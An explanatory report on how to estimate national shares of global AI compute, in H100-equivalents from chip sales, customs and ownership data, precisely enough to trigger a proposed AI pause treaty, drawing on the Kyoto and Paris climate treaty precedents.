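# Estimating national shares of global AI compute precisely enough to trigger a treaty

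## What a compute-share trigger requires someone to measure

A pause treaty is an agreement between states to halt the development of AI systems beyond a certain size or ability, for a fixed period or until the parties think it is safe to continue. Researchers who propose such treaties fear that very capable AI could escape human control or help people build weapons, and doubt that any state will hold back while its rivals carry on. No such treaty is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical tools that a treaty could use, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

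A conditional pause treaty lets the states that join it continue developing AI until a stated condition holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for a halt. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer in line would probably catch up within a couple of years. A government that believes these estimates has little reason to stop first, but more reason to promise to stop once enough others have made the same promise.

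Knowing who holds how much compute also matters after the pause begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers deciding whether to enter a pause. Cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. Verified safety research, matched on both sides, extends that to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

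The activation clause is the sentence in a treaty that fixes when its duties begin. Lawyers call it the entry-into-force clause. It usually counts ratifications, the formal acts by which states bind themselves after signing. The example throughout will be an invented clause:

> This treaty enters into force when states holding X% of global AI compute have ratified it.

X stands for whatever figure the negotiators agree on. The clause looks as if it needs one number, but it needs a fraction:

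compute share = AI compute of the participating states ÷ AI compute of the whole world

The participating states are those that have ratified the treaty. Their compute counts in both the numerator and the denominator of the share, while other states' compute counts only in the denominator. Suppose the participating states hold 6 million of the world's 10 million units of compute, a share of 60%. If an investigator then finds another million units hidden in a non-participating state, the share falls to 6/11, or about 55%. If the hidden million is in a participating state instead, the share rises to 7/11, or about 64%. The clause therefore cannot rely on the participating states' records alone. Someone also has to count the chips in states that have not ratified and have no duty to declare them.

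### Chips, units and intervals

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which are buildings or groups of buildings that supply computers with power, cooling and network links.

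*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two quantities that are both called "compute". FLOP (floating-point operations) is an amount of arithmetic, such as all the calculation that goes into training one model. FLOPS (FLOP per second) is the speed at which hardware can do arithmetic. The example clause concerns speed, since it depends on how much computing capacity a state holds, regardless of how that capacity is used.

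Chips differ greatly in speed, so a plain count of them would mislead. The usual solution is to convert every chip to H100-equivalents (H100e), so that a chip twice as fast as an Nvidia H100 counts as two. Scher and colleagues define one H100e as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This equals a "total processing performance" of 15,840, which is 990 multiplied by the 16 bits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. The unit ignores memory and the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues accept this simplification because they think raw speed matters more.

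A state's share of AI compute can be a share of the stock, which is the capacity installed on a given day, or of the flow, which is the capacity added over a period, usually a year. AI compute here means the stock unless a yearly flow is stated. When the total grows quickly, the two shares can differ widely. In the invented world above, the participating states hold 6 million of the 10 million H100e installed in January. During the year the world installs another 10 million, of which 3 million go to the participating states, so by December they hold 9 million of 20 million. Their share of the stock has dropped from 60% to 45%, and their share of the year's flow was only 30%, although no state has withdrawn and no chip has crossed a border. With X at 50, the clause's condition would have been met in January but not in December, so the clause has to name a date as well as a percentage.

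No one can inspect every chip in the world, so an estimate of the share should come with a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, typically with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. If the best estimate is 60% and the 90% interval runs from 52% to 68%, there is good evidence that the participating states have passed 50%, but only about an even chance that they have passed 60%.

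### How two climate treaties used shares

Two climate agreements have tied their entry into force to shares of emissions. States adopted the first, the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, in December 1997. Its activation clause, reproduced in the United Nations treaty record, required ratification by at least 55 states, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States signed but never ratified, so the 55% share could not be reached without Russia. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005, as the clause provided.

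Nobody had to measure emissions in 2004 to check whether the Kyoto Protocol's trigger had been met. The Protocol defined the 1990 emissions total as the amount the industrialised countries had themselves reported by the day of adoption, and the conference that adopted it published each country's figure, with percentages to one decimal place. After that, checking the trigger only required adding up the percentages of the countries that had ratified.

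The Paris Agreement of 2015 used the same method but counted emissions from the whole world. Under Article 21, the treaty would take effect thirty days after ratification by at least 55 parties that together accounted for "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of global greenhouse gas emissions. The article defines global emissions, for this purpose only, as the latest amounts the parties had communicated by the date of adoption.

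The resulting table, which the UNFCCC (the United Nations climate convention) published with the conference documents, is very rough. It puts China's share at 20.09% and the United States' at 17.89%, but the Chinese figure dates from 2005 and the American one from 2013. India's is from 2000, and a few countries' figures are from 1990. Five states have no figure. Niue, a Pacific island of about 2,000 people, is listed with almost the same emissions as Iceland, surely because of an error in the units. The table excludes emissions from land use because many states had not reported them and the rest had used differing methods. According to a note under the table, the total "does not represent an accurate estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions".

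The Paris Agreement's trigger worked even though its table gave percentages to two decimal places based on data up to 25 years old. UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* records that in October 2016 the secretariat's online tracker showed ratifications had passed 55%. The Agreement entered into force the following month. The figures only had to be agreed, and the parties had accepted the table in advance as the measure, so its errors could not reopen the question.

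An AI treaty could legally do the same and attach a table of national compute on the day of signature, but its negotiators would lack the kind of official data that climate negotiators had. The UNFCCC reporting guidelines require industrialised countries to submit national inventories in a common format, running from a base year to two years before submission. No official body counts AI chips in this way. Chipmakers know what they sold and cloud companies know what they installed, but neither group reports national totals to an international secretariat. A compute table would have to start from outside estimates, which any state could dispute if it disliked its own figure.

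A frozen table of compute shares would spare the parties later arguments about measurement, but it would also go out of date quickly. A ten-year-old emissions figure for China was wrong but still resembled the current one, whereas the H100, the chip the unit is named after, dates only from 2022. The legal shares would drift from the real ones throughout ratification, which took seven years for the Kyoto Protocol.

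### What the AI treaty drafts provide

Several groups have published treaty texts or detailed outlines for limiting AI. None of the four considered here uses a compute share as its trigger.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has the simplest activation clause. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Those states need not have any AI chips, so the clause lets the treaty take effect quickly but doesn't ensure that it covers any state with significant AI compute.

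The MIRI agreement instead names the states it needs. Its governing council initially consists of the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would be viable without both. But the articles on the coalition, revision and withdrawal, where one might expect a starting condition, contain none. None of the fifteen articles of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains one either. That closely related text, from the site If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Several of its deadlines run from the day the treaty enters into force, but no article fixes that day. Both texts are illustrations for governments to work from, so the gap is not a serious fault, but neither offers a model for a trigger clause.

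The fourth proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", in which the condition concerns danger, not membership. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would audit every model above a certain training size, and states would pause the development of any model that the institutes judged unacceptably risky. Scholefield, Martin and Barten think the treaty needs the United States and China to be effective, but their list of provisions includes no compute share and no terms for entry into force.

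Compute appears throughout this literature as a limit on a single project or facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. The outright bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP for a single training run, and some proposals also cap the speed of a computing cluster. An inspector can check these limits by visiting the site, but no single site visit can establish a country's share of the world total. The verification methods in these proposals mostly serve to catch a forbidden training run, and they only partly apply to measuring a share.

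The drafts do provide for counting chips, but too late for the example clause. Miotti would have each party report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware, but only once the treaty applies to that party. The If Anyone Builds It draft goes further, requiring each party to file a register of every cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days of entry into force and to update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. If every state filed such a register, together they would nearly supply the figures needed to apply the example clause. But those figures are needed before the treaty binds anyone, and they must cover states that may never join.

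A compute-share trigger also needs someone to measure the share. According to the notes to the same draft, the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties, and AI has no comparable body. There are proposals for chips that meter and report their own use, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they depend on mechanisms that governments cannot rely on yet. Anyone measuring the share at the end of 2026 therefore has to estimate it from sales figures, trade records and other indirect evidence.

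### The measuring task in order

For the example clause, the work runs as follows.

1. Settle the definitions: which processors count as AI chips, in which unit and on what date, and whether a chip belongs to the country where it stands, the country where its owner has its headquarters, or the country whose companies run work on it.
2. Estimate the world's installed stock in H100e, mainly from chip sales.
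3. Divide that stock among countries with the help of customs records and export licences.
4. Correct the national figures for smuggled chips and for computing that companies rent abroad.
5. Check the results against evidence that does not come from sales or trade, such as lists of data centres, satellite images and electricity use.
6. Add up the participating states, divide by the world total, and work out a 90% interval for the share.
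7. Compare that interval with X, and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to declare the treaty in force.

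## Deciding what counts as AI compute and which country it belongs to

Published figures for China's share of AI compute range from under 1% to about 15%. Most of that spread comes from how the estimators chose to compare different chips, which chips they chose to include, and how they chose to assign chips to countries. The example clause doesn't specify any of these choices.

### Converting chips to a common unit

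Many published estimates build on *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The database converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. Eight-bit numbers are less precise than 16-bit ones, but most chips can process about twice as many of them per second. Epoch chose 8-bit operations because the major AI companies now use them widely, both to train models and to run finished models for users (inference).

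Scher and colleagues defined the same unit by 16-bit speed. The two definitions agree for most chips, because halving the length of the numbers doubles both the chip's speed and the H100's.

The conversion for Huawei's Ascend 910C starts from its 16-bit speed, which You, Somala and Edelman (2025) give as 780 to 800 trillion operations per second in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. They found no published 8-bit figure, so they assume the 8-bit speed is about double, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion.

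910C: 1,500 to 1,600 ÷ 1,979 = 0.76 to 0.81 H100e

For Nvidia's B200, the online chip catalogue EvoKernel lists a 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion, which doubles to 4,500 trillion at 8 bits.

B200: 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.27 H100e

Nvidia sells most B200s inside a larger system, the GB200, where each chip is rated 10% higher. That brings the B200 to 2.5 H100e, the value in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. One B200 therefore counts for about as much as three 910Cs.

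The least certain step is the assumption that the 910C's 8-bit speed is double its 16-bit speed. When a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. If the 910C had no 8-bit mode, its score would fall to 0.40 H100e, although it would still be 0.81 on the 16-bit definition. You et al. estimate that Huawei made about 600,000 of these chips in 2025, so the assumption adds over 200,000 H100e, or about one percentage point of the world's stock at the end of that year.

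Memory causes a bigger problem. To answer a user, a chip has to fetch the model's data from memory repeatedly, and a fast processor is often idle while it waits. To comply with American export controls, Nvidia designed the H20 for China with little arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth (the rate at which data can move in and out of memory). It counts as only 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference, and estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million. If each one counted as a full H100, the share owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 would rise from just over 5% to about 11%. That overstates the share, because a unit based on inference would also raise the score of many other chips. The H200, for instance, counts the same as the H100 in H100e, but it has the same processor with more and better memory, according to IFP, an American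 think tank.

Epoch AI has since built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips presumably gain most from being measured this way, and export controls keep most of them out of China. An inference unit would therefore raise China's share by giving more weight to its H20 chips, and lower it by giving more weight to new chips that it mostly lacks. I would not assume that the two effects cancel.

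Rated speed is also only what the chipmaker claims. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips perform as promised, and nobody has published independent tests that would measure any shortfall. Even so, converting chip counts to compute by rated speed is much better than using the raw counts. As of October 2026, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share by number of chips was about 18%, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

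Negotiators could fix the conversion factors in an annex, much as the Paris conference published its emissions table. They would still need a rule for chips released after the treaty is signed. Basing that rule on rated operations per second has the advantage that anyone can look up the figure.

### Which chips count

Epoch's database covers five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, but leaving out the rest mostly undercounts China. ChinaTalk lists nine smaller Chinese makers, led by Alibaba's T-Head with about 470,000 chips. Their chips are slow, and all nine makers together total roughly 204,000 H100e. That is 1% of the world's stock, but counting it adds nearly a fifth to what Chinese companies own.

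The age of the chips matters less. Epoch's figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and they include chips that owners have since retired. A chip's working life is three to six years, according to You and colleagues, so some of the oldest have probably gone. But the world's stock tripled in 2025, so chips from the early years are a small part of the total. An age limit would mainly raise the shares of the countries that bought most recently. The United States acquired 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, 何 reports, compared with 72% of everything added since 2022.

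Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and around 12 million if it takes six. If the delay is the same everywhere, the total falls but national shares stay roughly the same. If it differs between countries, the shares can change. Suppose the participating states have bought 14 million of the 20 million, or 70%. If 60% of their chips are running, against 80% elsewhere, their share of running compute is 8.4 million out of 13.2 million, or 64%.

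A single stockpile of chips may be large enough to matter. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. They amount to 600,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire estimated output for 2025, and would count if the treaty covered all delivered chips but not if it covered only running ones. The treaty would also have to specify whether Hong Kong, which has its own customs territory, counts as China. Chips that Nvidia has not yet sold matter less. Epoch AI excludes them from its ownership figures, and Nvidia's whole inventory at the end of 2025 was worth about 30% of a quarter's sales.

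Planned data centres should not count, as a widely different ranking from 2025 shows. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, gave the United States 39.6 million H100e, about half of the world's compute. The United Arab Emirates came second with 23 million, and China had only 0.4 million. The ranking also lists the number of chips in each country, but these numbers are inconsistent with the compute figures. The Emirates' 23 million H100e would have to come from 188,000 chips, or over 120 H100e per chip, while a B200 is equivalent to 2.5. The top ten countries add up to 79 million H100e, about four times what the chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

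The most likely explanation is that the ranking includes the announced speed of campuses that had not been built and had no chip count. Epoch's dataset of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips wired together to work as one machine) does contain such entries. When Federal Reserve (2026) staff charted the dataset, they put planned clusters in a separate panel running to 2030, and left China out of that panel because so little is known about Chinese plans. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses only the 482 clusters in the dataset with a confirmed location and speed. Among these, the United States has 77.6% of the compute and China 10.8%, and the Emirates are no longer close to either. A treaty that counted announced projects would also be easy to abuse, since a government could raise or lower a share just by making an announcement.

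### One server hall in three countries

Suppose a data hall in Johor, in southern Malaysia, contains 10,000 B200s in GB200 systems, or 25,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). A Singaporean company owns the chips and rents all of them to a Chinese company, whose engineers train models on them from Beijing.

The 25,000 H100e belong to Malaysia if counted by location, because the chips are there. They belong to Singapore if counted by ownership, because the owner has its headquarters there, and to China if counted by use, because a Chinese company runs the work. Each basis is correct for its own question, but an estimator must not mix them, because the hall would then appear in two national totals or in none.

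ChinaTalk describes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses through the American company Oracle. The cluster counts toward Malaysia by location, China by use and, if Oracle owns the chips, the United States by ownership.

Each basis needs further rules. An owner may be a joint venture or may have pledged the chips to a lender. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, based on which company controls the hardware. A user may be a company with customers in fifty countries. Because a company can set up a subsidiary wherever it likes, the treaty would have to trace each subsidiary to its ultimate parent.

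Of the three, ownership has the most detailed public estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates it by dividing chip sales among buyers. Nvidia tells investors that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch's researchers split that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, check the result against each company's capital spending, and allow for the discount large buyers get. They assign Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and all of Huawei's to China. They estimate Nvidia's sales to China largely from the special models it made for that market.

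On this count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

The use basis is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. The range for the chips Google designed and owns is proportionally narrower, at 3.1 to 4.5 million. The median estimates for the five leading American developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, less than half of the running total. Nobody has published a figure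 for who uses the rest, so the American share on the use basis is unknown.

### The published shares side by side

The other basis is location, which has two main kinds of estimate. Epoch's estimate of 72% for the United States comes from customs records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead adds up known clusters and gets about 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

| Estimate | Date | Basis | United States | China |
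|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records | October 2026 | Location, chips sold since 2022 | about 72% | about 10% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | Location, listed clusters | about 75% | about 15% |
| Visuals for Humans | 2025 | Location, clusters with confirmed place and speed | 77.6% | 10.8% |
| Voronoi | 2025 | Location, apparently with planned sites | about half | under 1% |
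| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Ownership | 71%, five companies only | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | About end of 2025 | Use | no estimate | about 14% |

The United States' 71% share by ownership and 72% share by location are close only by coincidence, because the 71% counts only the five largest American owners. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, xAI had about 550,000, and Tesla reported 120,000. Adding these three raises the American ownership share to nearly 79%, and smaller owners would raise it further. American companies also build data centres abroad, so those chips count towards ownership but not location. The gap between the two shares is therefore probably seven points or more.

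Definitions and coverage explain most of the gap between the 5% and 14% estimates of China's share. Chinese companies' official purchases come to about 1.1 million H100e. Smuggled chips add 660,000 on Epoch AI's median estimate, which brings China's share to about 9%, and including the nine small makers raises it to about 10%. Adding the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are rented abroad brings it to about 15%. The rented chips are not counted twice, because Epoch's smuggling figure includes only chips physically moved into China. ChinaTalk's own total is slightly lower because it assumes less smuggling.

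Some of the error comes from quantities that nobody can observe well. Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a spread of more than six percentage points of the world's stock, and changing the definition of AI compute would not narrow it. Other errors are simple mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its ownership data, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. An error of that size in the denominator turns a true share of 71% into 68%.

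The fall in China's share on the location basis, from 15% in April 2025 to 10% in October 2026, is harder to explain. It could be real, since the world's stock probably more than tripled in between, and both figures would be right if China took about 8% of the additions. But the cluster list leaves only 10% for all countries other than the United States and China, while the customs figures leave 18%. I suspect the list misses many smaller sites in those countries, which would make its shares for the United States and China too high.

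About 16% of the world's compute remains after counting the American companies named above and the Chinese ones, and the ownership data do not yet assign it to any country. Small cloud companies own much of it. Some of what they own is part of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own. Nvidia's main customers of this kind are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Some of the smuggled chips must also be in this 16%. If a treaty's outcome depended on those countries, the current ownership data would not be enough to determine it.

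### Which basis suits a pause

The trigger is meant to ensure that enough of the world's compute will stop when the treaty takes effect. That suggests asking, for each way of assigning compute to a country, which government can switch the chips off.

The use basis is closest to the activity the treaty would halt. If China joins and orders its companies to stop training large models, the work in Johor stops, wherever the chips are. But the Singaporean owner can then rent the chips to a developer from a state that has not joined, and the clause would have counted 25,000 H100e as covered when they were only changing customers. Who uses the chips can also change quickly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100e, from its rival xAI. If the two companies had been from different countries, the deal would have changed national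 shares without any chips moving. Cloud companies also keep their customer lists private. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones how much of their compute served Chinese firms and got no answer.

Ownership is easier to estimate, because large companies publish accounts and rarely move their headquarters. It also reflects real power, since the US government can give Microsoft orders about data centres in other countries. Five American companies own 71% of the total, so the treaty would cover most of the world's chips if the United States alone signed. But owners can sell. If only Singapore has joined, the hall in Johor can be sold to a buyer from outside the treaty and keep running, because Singapore has no police there to stop it.

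The state where the chips are located, such as Malaysia, can send inspectors, cut the electricity or seize the hardware, whoever owns or rents the chips. This is the main argument for assigning compute by location, which also fits the registers in the treaty drafts, since they list chips by site. Engineers are also working on ways to check where a chip is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes a growing interest in such checks among American policymakers trying to stop smuggling.

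One good objection is that chips are portable, so an owner who expects Malaysia to join can ship them out beforehand. Another is that a government with legal authority over a building may not use it against a powerful foreign company or its home state. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) argues more generally that neither a firm's headquarters nor its production site is enough to establish government control.

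A cautious treaty could answer both by counting a hall only if the host state and the owner's home state have both joined. The Johor hall would then need Malaysia and Singapore. This rule would produce a lower share and delay the start of the pause, and it would need two good datasets where there is now one and a half. For a first treaty I think location alone is the better choice, with a separate duty on each party to stop its own companies from renting or buying compute in states outside the agreement. The example clause would then read:

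> This treaty enters into force when the states that have ratified it have on their territory at least X% of the world's installed AI compute, measured in H100e on the last day of the preceding calendar year.

"Installed" here means running in a data centre, which excludes the crates in Hong Kong and the campuses that are planned but not built. Sales figures, the best evidence for the world total, will therefore always include chips some months before they count as installed under the clause.

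## Estimating the world total from chip sales

Most of the companies that design AI chips publish accounts, but these report money and only rarely numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its sales database, describes how the researchers get from one to the other. For most makers the calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × a model's share of that revenue ÷ the model's average price

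The researchers repeat this for each model and quarter, convert the results to H100e and add them up. The revenue figures usually come from company accounts, but the prices and each model's share of revenue are mostly estimates.

### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into "compute" and "networking". Compute revenue comes from AI chips and the servers around them, except for a few per cent from software and cloud services, which the example below ignores.

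Between February and April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, its slower chip for China. That was about 13% of its compute revenue, so the total must have been about $35.4 billion. Nvidia told investors that "nearly 70%" came from Blackwell, its newest generation, which was mostly B200s at the time. The remaining 17% came from Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200.

Nvidia publishes no price list, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures for Hopper of 4 million chips and $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 per chip. The B200's price is harder to estimate because most buyers get it in racks of 72 chips. Analysts put the price of a rack at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but that includes cables and switches that Nvidia books as networking. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip and admits that the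 width of the range is "somewhat unprincipled".

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $24.8 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 670,000 | 1.67 million |
| H100 and H200 | $6.0 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 230,000 | 0.23 million |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 | 400,000 | 0.06 million |
| Total | $35.4 billion | | | 1.3 million | 1.96 million |

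The B200 makes up about half of the chips but 85% of the compute, so the estimate depends most on its price. Assuming a price of $33,000 gives sales of 750,000 B200s, while assuming $42,000 gives only 590,000. That difference alone changes the estimate of the quarter's total compute by about 400,000 H100 equivalents.

A Monte Carlo simulation turns such ranges into an interval. A program picks a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the 90% interval. In a sample record from the documentation by You and colleagues, the estimate for the A100, Hopper's predecessor, in February and March 2022 is 148,000 chips, with an interval of 113,000 to 191,000.

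### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own data centres, so an estimate can't start from its chip revenue. Google buys them from Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, and roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the custom-processor revenue to Google.

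TPU prices are not public either, so the researchers estimate what a chip costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The researchers think the newest TPU in their 2025 data, the v7, costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and that Broadcom's margin is between 50% and 65%. At those margins, a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 to $14,300, so a billion dollars would buy between 70,000 and 100,000 chips. The researchers also have to decide which TPU generations Google was buying in each quarter. They know little about this and rely heavily on conversations with experts.

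The resulting intervals are wide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a second database, on AI chip components, estimates that Broadcom delivered 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with an interval of 261,000 to 628,000. For the older v6e alone, the interval is 29,000 to 229,000.

For Amazon, You and colleagues initially worked from buildings instead of revenue. In January 2026 they used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two campuses Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged this to be about half of all Trainium2s in existence, which gave a total of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

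AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in selling AI chips to other companies, reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single data-centre figure. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but their share of revenue in most quarters is a guess. In the second quarter of 2025, AMD's data-centre revenue was $3.24 billion. If AI chips made up 25% to 40% of that, their revenue was $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. AMD's main models at the time sold for between $10,000 and $20,000. Dividing the lowest revenue by the highest price gives 40,000 chips, and dividing the highest revenue by the lowest price gives 130,000. The simulated range is narrower because two extreme values rarely occur in the same draw.

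### Huawei and Cambricon

The researchers have no usable accounts for Huawei, so they rely on outside analysts, who disagree about 2025. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips, most of them the newer 910C. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 700,000, half of them the older and slower 910B. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000.

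| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not stated | not stated | 200,000 | 160,000 at most |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, which excludes both Bernstein's estimate and the Commerce Department's. Its researchers trust SemiAnalysis more because its work is far more detailed. They also suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, while Huawei had been importing processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) and memory. Both reasons are sensible, but they don't justify giving the other estimates almost no weight. An interval covering all the estimates would run from about 160,000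 to 620,000 H100e, or under 1% to about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

Analysts agree more about Huawei's output in 2024. Most estimate that it made 400,000 to 450,000 910Bs, though the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. Adding about 50,000 910Cs gives a total of 180,000 H100e, with an interval of 130,000 to 240,000.

Counting chips is much easier when a company publishes unit sales, as does Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker that Epoch AI has added to the database. Its annual report gives 117,436 chips sold in 2025. About 7,200 of these were small chips for devices outside data centres, so roughly 110,000 were AI chips. Their speed is uncertain. The researchers count each chip as 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit speed, but doubling the reported 16-bit speed would give 0.35.

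### The published error bands

According to Epoch AI, the upper bound of most 90% intervals in the database is about twice the lower bound. The researchers don't publish a single error band for each chipmaker, and the intervals vary in width.

| Maker | Main evidence | Example | Estimate | Interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue, estimated prices | A100s, early 2022 | 148,000 chips | 113,000–191,000 | 1.7 |
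| Google | Broadcom's revenue, estimated cost and margin | TPUs, first quarter of 2026 | 441,000 chips | 261,000–628,000 | 2.4 |
| Amazon | Company statement of February 2026 | Trainium2s by the end of 2025 | 1.4 million chips | about 10% either way, informally | 1.2 |
| AMD | Partly disclosed revenue, estimated prices | Typical model and quarter | varies | typical for the database | about 2 |
| Huawei | Outside analysts | Output in 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 450,000–620,000 | 1.4 |
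| Cambricon | Units in the annual report | Sales in 2025 | 110,000 chips | none | n/a |

The Huawei interval is narrower than the Nvidia one, although the evidence for Huawei is much weaker. A simulation's results can vary only as much as its input ranges allow, and the input ranges for Huawei are close to one analyst's figures.

### How the bands compare with later evidence

In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counts the two dies in each one separately.) The sales model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is only 2% below Huang's, but it has too many Hoppers and too few of the faster Blackwells, so its estimate in H100e is 7% lower, at about 10.7 million against 11.5 million.

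A 15% miss on Blackwell would fit easily within an interval spanning a factor of two, but it is hard to explain by price alone. For the same revenue to buy 3 million chips, the average price would have to be 15% lower than the model assumes, or about $31,500 for a B200, which is below the range in the example above. Epoch AI suggests that some revenue attributed to Hopper may have come from Blackwell, or that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes. The researchers left the gap unresolved.

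This was also not a blind test, since Huang had spoken before the database came out. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers later fixed a bug that had made Nvidia's prices too high. The corrected model then estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently sold, so they raised their price assumptions to compensate. Adjusting a model to the best evidence is reasonable, but it means the close match for Hopper is not evidence that the model would have produced the same result without the adjustment.

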